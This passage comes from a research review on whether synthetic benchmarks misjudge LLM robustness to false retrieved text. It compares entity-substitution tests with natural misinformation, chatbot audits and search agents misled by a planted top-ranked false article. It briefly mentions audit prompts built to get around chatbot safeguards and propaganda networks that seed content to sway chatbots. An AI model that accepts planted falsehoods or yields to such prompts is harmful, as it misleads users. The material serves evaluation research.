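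The comparison also does not separate synthetic from natural falsehoods. The conflicting passages from Natural Questions are also synthetic, made by substituting entities with the method of Longpre and colleagues. So the large gains on one synthetic dataset did not carry over even to another synthetic dataset with longer passages. Of the three datasets, only DRUID has conflicting text that people wrote for their own purposes, and the correct answer for many of those items is "None" because the evidence does not settle the claim.

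Among the Qwen2.5 models, instruction tuning, which is further training to follow users' requests, correlated with lower scores on conflicting CounterFact sentences (−0.36) and higher scores on conflicting DRUID evidence (+0.40). For example, the instruction-tuned 32B model scored 4.9% on CounterFact and 43.2% on DRUID, while the version trained only to predict text scored 77.6% and 19.8%. A researcher using only one of these datasets would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a researcher using only the other about whether instruction tuning makes models better or worse at using evidence that contradicts them.

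The artificial text may not be the cause here either, because the two datasets may reward different abilities. Hagström and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models are better at answering "None" when evidence is insufficient, as many DRUID items require. They also suggest that these models are more critical of unreliable sentences, a tendency that CounterFact penalizes.

BCU rewards faithfulness to the supplied context. When a better prompt raised GPT-4.1 mini's BCU on conflicting CounterFact sentences from 2.6% to 100%, the share of true answers fell from 95.3% to zero. A developer who wants a model to resist falsehoods would consider this a failure. CUB shows that a change in behaviour on one dataset may not carry over to another, but it does not directly measure whether a defence against false text carries over.

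One technique has the model assess whether a passage is relevant before using it. Models often labelled CounterFact's false sentences irrelevant because these contradicted their own knowledge, which they had been instructed to ignore. They did this less often with the longer passages in the other datasets, which give a model more reason to treat the text as credible. Rejecting false text as irrelevant may therefore be a better defence against isolated sentences than against real pages. Corrective RAG's relevance check likewise failed to protect models from misleading Reddit posts.

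### When synthetic training helps

Training on artificial changes can still prepare a model for changes that people make. To test whether models cope with such changes, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, replaced passages from question-answering datasets with later versions from Wikipedia's revision histories. They kept only questions whose answer still appeared in the new version. Most of the edits improved the wording or added detail, though a few were vandalism. The new passages are natural text, but they are not falsehoods about the question, so the experiment does not test whether a model resists a false passage.

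Wu and colleagues first tested encoder models, an older type that includes BERT and marks an answer in the passage instead of writing one. Editing the passages made little difference on average. The researchers then built harder test sets from the cases these models had failed, and retrained the models with edited passages added to their training data. DeBERTa-large, one of the strongest, improved from 78.5 to 81.5 on the edited passages of one test set, where 100 means perfect overlap with the right answers. Its score on the original passages fell from 92.5 to 91.8.

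Training the models on synthetic changes, made with 13 methods that alter characters or words, also helped them handle real edits, sometimes more than training on real edits did. This is encouraging because earlier research on machine translation had found that training on synthetic errors did not carry over to natural ones. A developer without a large collection of real edits could apparently get much of the benefit by generating synthetic ones.

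For larger language models, Wu and colleagues put two pairs of original and changed passages in the prompt as examples instead of retraining the models. They judged success by how much accuracy fell between original and edited passages. On the test set in which every question has an answer, examples with real edits reduced this drop for 5 of 12 models, and examples with synthetic changes reduced it for 6.

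These modest counts are still too favourable, because the relative fall in accuracy can shrink when a model gets worse on both original and edited passages. With examples of real edits, OLMo 7B's relative fall went from 8.1% to 0.6%, but its accuracy dropped from 90.2% to 76.5% on the original passages and from 82.9% to 76.1% on the edited ones. Examples of real edits improved accuracy on edited passages only for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and synthetic examples did so only for Mistral 7B. Examples in a prompt, real or synthetic, therefore seem to be an unreliable defence.

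*MiniCheck*, by Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), gives a more clearly positive result on a different task. They trained small models to judge whether a document supports a statement, using examples in which GPT-4 had followed a fixed procedure to create realistic factual errors. They then tested the models on human-labelled statements that language models had written in ordinary use, such as summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. The best version, with 770 million parameters, was about as accurate as GPT-4 at roughly one four-hundredth of the cost.

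MiniCheck probably benefited from a close match between training and use. In both cases, a model wrote the errors and the document contained everything needed to detect them. The caption detectors often lacked the fact that would expose a false caption, because it was in neither the photograph nor the text. MiniCheck's success is also weak evidence about natural misinformation, because MiniCheck checks whether a statement agrees with a document, not whether the document is true. If a retrieved page claimed that vaccine production would kill half a million sharks, an answer that repeated the claim would probably pass the check.

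## Whether synthetic tests misjudge robustness in use

Several researchers argue that synthetic tests give a wrong picture of how models behave in use. Their argument has three steps:

1. Synthetic passages differ from the text that models meet in use.
2. Models respond to those differences.
3. Scores on synthetic passages therefore misstate how robust models are in use.

Synthetic tests could misjudge robustness in four ways. A test might get the level wrong, reporting for example that a model accepts 46% of falsehoods when it accepts 11% in use. It might also rank models in the wrong order, favour a remedy that fails in use, or suggest a wrong explanation of why models fail. A test can make one of these errors without the others. For example, a test that overstates every model's acceptance rate by the same amount still ranks the models correctly.

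### What a search returns

In most synthetic tests, every question comes with a false passage, whereas only some ordinary searches return conflicting answers. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024), annotators read the top Google results for 1,510 unambiguous factual questions. Different results suggested different answers for about 25% of the questions. The share was about 20% for questions beginning with "who" and almost 40% for those beginning with "how".

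Some of these conflicts would probably disappear if a model read the full pages. Liu and colleagues' QACC dataset uses the short snippets that Google shows under each link. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) found that snippets often leave out what a reader needs to reconcile conflicting answers. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history.

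Cattan and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, therefore took longer extracts from the pages themselves. Two annotators labelled the kind of conflict in the results for each of 458 queries, and a third reviewed their labels.

| What the search results contained | Queries |
|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 |
| Different answers that are compatible | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 |
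| Outdated information | 62 |
| Misinformation | 5 |

Cattan and colleagues suggest that misinformation is rare among top results because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. However, they warn that their proportions, including the 5 in 458, do not reflect ordinary searches. They took their queries from datasets likely to produce conflicts, such as questions about fast-changing facts and debatable yes-or-no questions. Queries about rumours or propaganda would presumably turn up much more misinformation.

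One of the five cases looks very much like a synthetic falsehood, because the writer of a page replaced one date with another, as an entity-substitution program would. The question was when the fifth season of *Prison Break* came out, and the page gave 30 May 2017, the date of the last episode. The season began on 4 April.

Synthetic tests differ from ordinary use most clearly in how often false text appears. Differences in the text itself are less consistent. Models respond to some features, such as how directly a passage supports a wrong answer, but these features don't reliably distinguish natural from synthetic text. In the health experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues, real harmful pages misled GPT-4.1 more than machine rewrites did, but less than texts a model wrote from scratch. Therefore, no fixed correction could convert a score on synthetic text into a score on natural text.

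### How the mix sets the level

Even if a test measures each kind of falsehood accurately, its overall score depends on how many of each kind it includes:

overall acceptance rate = sum over all kinds of (share of that kind × acceptance rate for that kind)

In the medical test by Omar and colleagues, models accepted about 9% of forum myths and 46% of invented recommendations in discharge notes. The table shows the overall acceptance rate these figures would produce for three hypothetical mixes of the two.

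| Forum myths | Invented recommendations | Overall acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 27.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 44% |

The same models could therefore look fairly safe or quite dangerous without any change in their behaviour. To choose the right row, a hospital would have to know which falsehoods its own system receives. Errors in patients' notes may be more common in that system than forum posts about garlic, while the opposite is probably true for a public chatbot.

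The formula also assumes that models accept each kind of falsehood as often in use as they did in the test. This may not hold, because the medical prompt asked models to look for errors, which users rarely do, and a true document beside the false one can change the result. Better weights would not fix this, because they only correct how common each kind of falsehood is.

### Search agents in an artificial web

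*The Synthetic Web*, from March 2026, shows how much the frequency of false text matters. The researchers built four small internets, each with about 20 sites, and made 43% of the sites unreliable. Models could search and read without limit before answering. In half of the runs, the search tool also placed one false article, written for that question, at the top of the first set of results. Each model answered 587 questions ten times under each condition.

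| Model | Accuracy without the article | Accuracy with the article | Relative accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, hardly used the search tool and got almost everything wrong under both conditions. People who answered a small sample of questions from one of the internets scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so a careful reader could find the true answers.

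The models had less help than a chatbot usually has, because the researchers had removed questions that a strong model could answer from memory and the prompt did not tell models to check their sources. Every question in the second condition also had its own false article. If a deceiver instead placed such an article above the other results for 1% of questions, GPT-5's overall accuracy would be 64.6%, barely lower than without any false articles. Its accuracy on the targeted questions would still be 18.2%.

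### How audits choose their questions

Audits of finished chatbots come closer to ordinary use because they test real products on the live web, but the auditors still choose the questions.

For its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard's analysts take 10 claims from its catalogue of provably false claims spreading online and write three chatbot prompts about each. One asks about the claim neutrally, another assumes it is true, and a "malign" prompt is designed to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. An answer that repeats the claim counts as misinformation even if it also urges caution.

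NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten chatbots it audited repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they did not answer fell from 31% to zero. The chatbots therefore got worse if only repeating a false claim counts as a failure, but better if a non-answer counts too, because the combined rate fell from 49% to 35%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026.

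The choice of prompts has an equally large effect. *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) describes an audit of the French chatbot Le Chat with false claims about the war in Iran. In English, Le Chat repeated the claim in response to 1 of 10 neutral prompts, 6 of 10 leading ones and 8 of 10 malign ones. The headline figure of 50% weights the three kinds equally. If 90% of users' prompts were neutral, 9% leading and 1% malign, the same answers would give a rate of about 15%. This mix is invented too, but equal weights are no less arbitrary. Ten prompts of each kind are also too few for precise rates.

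NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign prompts on the grounds that people use chatbots to confirm what they already believe or to produce propaganda. That is a good reason to include such prompts, but it does not show how much weight they should have.

Rates also vary widely within natural misinformation. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.5, on pro-China falsehoods. Their main figures exclude malign prompts, so they are not comparable with the 35% from August 2025. The table shows how often the chatbots repeated these falsehoods.

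| Target of the claims | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| The West | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

Lin and Blachez attribute the differences to the available sources. Chinese state media dominate the Mandarin-language web, and foreign outlets report little local news from Taiwan. An audit that used only English-language claims about the West would have reported less than half the rate of one that used only Mandarin-language claims about Taiwan.

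NPR and NewsGuard also started from known falsehoods when they tested six chatbots. Google objected that questions like theirs are "rare" and do not represent normal use. The objection is fair, but it does not make the results wrong, because such an audit estimates how often a chatbot repeats a falsehood once someone asks about it, not how often people ask.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants with ordinary questions about the news. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Radiodays Europe reports that there were 30 core questions. One was "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?", according to the German broadcaster DW.

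Journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* also reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information. ASIS International notes that in the BBC's share of the research, the proportion of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

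These questions are probably much closer to what people ask, but the results don't show how often chatbots accept false text, because a chatbot can invent a detail or miss a recent event without having read a false page. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's study of Google's summaries has a similar limitation, because it did not check whether the cited pages were true. To measure the real mix of true and false pages, researchers would have to ask chatbots ordinary questions and fact-check the pages they retrieve. The companies that run chatbots could do this with their own records of queries and sources.

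### The order of models

A developer choosing between models may only need a test that ranks them correctly, even if it misjudges how robust each one is. In *The Synthetic Web*, the four stronger models rank in the same order by accuracy with and without the false article. But o3 had a smaller relative drop in accuracy than GPT-5, so the ranking depends partly on whether the developer wants the most correct answers or the smallest relative drop.

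The ranking of models is less stable across different kinds of text. On *ClashEval*'s altered pages, Claude Sonnet replaced fewer of its correct answers with false ones than GPT-4o did. On RAGuard's misleading Reddit posts, Claude 3.5 lost more accuracy than GPT-4o and ended up less accurate. The tasks differed, and perhaps the Claude versions did too, so the origin of the text may not explain the reversal. In CUB, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 32B also swapped ranks between datasets, but CUB measures faithfulness, not robustness.

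Natural tests can also disagree with each other. In the audit by Lin and Blachez, Meta AI repeated false claims 10% of the time in English and 25% in Mandarin. ChatGPT averaged 13% across both languages and did worse in English than in Mandarin. Meta AI therefore did better than ChatGPT in English but worse in Mandarin. With only 20 such prompts per chatbot in each language, the gap in English may be only one or two answers.

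Models may therefore rank differently on natural misinformation than on synthetic falsehoods, but there is too little evidence to say how often this happens. Ranking many models on both kinds of text and calculating how well the two rankings agree would help. Omar and colleagues tested 20 models on forum myths and invented recommendations, so their data could be used to make a first estimate for medicine.

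### The choice of remedy

A remedy that works on edited passages may not help with real conflicts. Liu and colleagues tried one called "Discern and Answer", which earlier researchers had designed for edited passages. The model has to identify the altered passages and ignore them. Liu and colleagues trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, to do this with QACC's search results. They trained other versions to answer directly, to side with the majority of the results, or to explain their reasoning before answering, using human-written explanations.

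They then tested all four versions on natural conflicts from QACC and on a synthetic set in which entity substitution had altered half the passages for each question. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| What Phi-3 learned to do | Natural conflicts | Synthetic conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 44.4% | 29.7% |
| Side with the majority | 44.4% | 29.7% |
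| Find and ignore altered passages | 38.2% | 28.2% |
| Explain, then answer | 47.3% | 33.2% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that Discern and Answer failed because conflicts on the web involve more than a few swapped names. But it also came last on the synthetic set, whose passages did have swapped names. A developer would have chosen the same remedy from either set of results. This is one of the few direct comparisons of remedies on both kinds of text, and it favours the synthetic test. One important gap is that Phi-3 learned every method from natural conflicts. Training on edited passages might have made Discern and Answer look better on the synthetic set.

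The effect of a prompt also depends on the model. Without any training, a Discern and Answer prompt with one worked example raised Phi-3's score on natural conflicts from 42.5% to 44.0%, but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 42.5% to 39.1% and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 35.8% to 31.4%.

The prompt worked very well on CUB's one-sentence items but not on its longer passages. This is evidence that synthetic tests do misjudge robustness in use, though it mainly applies to very simple items, not synthetic ones in general.

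Another weakness of tests that contain only falsehoods is that they reward a model for settling on one answer. That is appropriate when the conflict comes from misinformation, but when opinions really differ, a good answer describes the disagreement. In experiments by Cattan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning before it answered, handled only 36.2% of conflicting opinions appropriately. This rose to 73.3% when they had it identify the kind of conflict first, while its score on queries without a conflict fell from 78.4% to 74.7%. A benchmark of false passages would have missed both changes.

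### Explaining why a model fails

The greatest advantage of synthetic tests is that a researcher can change one feature of a passage and leave the rest alone. Results from natural misinformation usually have several possible explanations. For example, NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a narrative than in those where it succeeded. These sources may have misled Claude, or they may dominate the search results only on obscure topics, where Claude would have struggled anyway. Removing those pages from the search results and asking again would help to separate the two explanations, but it would artificially change the evidence.

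*The Synthetic Web* attributes the collapse in accuracy to "positional anchoring", meaning that models rely too heavily on the top result. But its main experiment compared results with the false article at the top to results without the article, so it could not separate the effect of the article's position from the effect of its content. The detailed, tailored content could have caused most of the drop wherever the article appeared. GPT-5 used its tools about as often with the false article (6.61 times per question) as without it (6.45), which fits either explanation. The researchers could easily settle the matter by moving the article down the list in the same artificial web.

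An explanation of why a model rejected a synthetic passage can also be correct but irrelevant in use. The model may have rejected the edited passage about London because it mentioned the Washington Monument, but a person who wanted to mislead readers would not have left that mention in.

### Deliberate deception

The mix formula gives an average acceptance rate, which is suitable for unplanned mistakes. People who deceive on purpose can choose whichever kind of text works best, so the highest acceptance rate matters more than the average against them. In the medical example, that rate is 46%, even if 95% of the falsehoods in circulation are forum myths.

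Some real influence campaigns use methods that resemble synthetic tests. Le Chat repeated to NewsGuard the false claim that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had bought a Boeing 747 to turn it into a "doomsday plane". It cited EUInfo.net, a fake news site registered one day before it published the story. Blachez traces the claim to Storm-1516, a Russian influence campaign that often creates such sites. A new site with an invented story on a subject that real news outlets have not covered is quite similar to what *The Synthetic Web* puts at the top of its search results.

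The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, relies on volume instead. NewsGuard reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 per claim on average. This repetition may be effective, since all 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?* preferred a repeated claim to one from a more credible source. Many of the Pravda articles are AI-generated, so a passage written by a language model can imitate this propaganda better than one written by a volunteer.

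This weakens the argument that synthetic wording makes a test unrealistic. The claims may still differ from those in real misinformation, because researchers often replace a fact with a random one of the same type, while propagandists pick claims that some people would like to believe.

A worst-case test measures only the damage a false text does once it has reached the model, and getting it there may be the hardest part for a deceiver. Search engines try to demote unreliable sites, and a false story about a well-covered event has to compete with many accurate ones. A developer therefore also needs to know how often deceivers succeed in placing a text, which synthetic tests cannot measure.

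### Faults in natural tests

Replacing synthetic tests with natural ones would introduce other errors, such as contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test items or their fact-checks during training.

In *TripleFact*, Xu and Yan (2025) measured how much contamination could inflate scores by training GPT-4o mini on material from their own tests, including the correct labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score rose from 0.40 to 0.52 on news stories that people had written for the test, and from 0.62 to 0.85 on recent claims from the social network X. When it was trained instead on articles about similar subjects, without the test items, it scored 0.42 and 0.57 respectively. The model seems to have gained from seeing the correct labels, not from knowing the subject. Because Xu and Yan planted the material themselves, these figures indicate how much a leak could inflate scores, not how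 much leaks have inflated published ones.

Xu and Yan also used a synthetic edit, entity substitution, to detect memorisation of a natural dataset of political claims. They replaced real names with invented ones, so that a claim about Pfizer became a claim about "VaxGen". A model that judges the content should do about equally well on both versions. After the heaviest training on test labels, GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 18 percentage points lower on the renamed claims. For the 17 models that Xu and Yan had not contaminated, the change ranged from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of 3. Memorised names therefore seem to have given most of these models little help, though a model could still recognise a well-known claim without them.

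Familiar wording can also inflate scores. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested eight small open models whose training data are public. As in their later study of Wikipedia edits, they used revised passages that still contained the answer, but they also measured how similar each passage was to the version in a model's training data. The models' accuracy generally fell as similarity fell, while people's accuracy showed no consistent decline. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OLMo 2 7B scored 71.1% on the most similar passages and 12.5% on the least similar.

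A score of 12.5% on yes-or-no questions is far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because Wu and colleagues had removed the questions a model could answer correctly without the passage. On the rest, a model that ignored the passage and repeated its first answer would score zero. OLMo 2 may therefore have answered from memory when the passage looked unfamiliar.

These passages were accurate, so the result does not show how models respond to misinformation. Its implication for robustness is also unclear, because if models give less weight to unfamiliar text, they may miss an accurate update but also resist a new falsehood. Either effect could make a benchmark built from old web pages a poor predictor of how a model will respond to pages written after its training.

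Natural tests also become outdated once their results are public. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. Repeating the audit with the same questions would partly measure these fixes. However, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots repeated false claims both before and after it had published articles about those claims.

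Selection can also make a test unrepresentative, as it did with RAGuard's misleading posts, even when people wrote the text for their own purposes. NewsGuard's catalogue contains only claims that NewsGuard can prove false, so it leaves out much of the misinformation that works through framing or omission.

### What a sound test would report

A sound test would include both natural misinformation and synthetic falsehoods and report a separate acceptance rate for each. The two sets of claims should match as closely as those in the earlier experiment with original and rewritten documents. The results should also include each model's accuracy without a passage, the date its training data ended, and the date the false claims began to circulate.

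True passages are just as necessary, because a model that distrusts everything would accept no falsehoods. The table compares two invented models, assuming that natural and synthetic falsehoods are equally common.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural misinformation accepted | 10% | 5% |
| Synthetic falsehoods accepted | 45% | 20% |
| True passages rejected | 5% | 30% |
| Errors per 100 passages, if 5 are false | 6 | 29 |
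| Errors per 100 passages, if 80 are false | 23 | 16 |

Model B does better than Model A on both kinds of falsehood, so it would score higher on a test without true passages. In ordinary use, where most passages are true, it would make nearly five times as many errors as Model A. It becomes the better choice only when more than 62.5% of passages are false, which might happen on a subject where one side's propaganda dominates.

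Any overall score should come with its weights and the reason for choosing them. Where nobody knows the real mix, researchers can calculate the score for several plausible mixes and also report the worst single rate for readers concerned about deliberate deception. If one model does better under every plausible mix, the exact weights don't matter. If the order changes, researchers should report the mix at which it changes, such as the 62.5% in this example, so that developers can judge which side their own system falls on.
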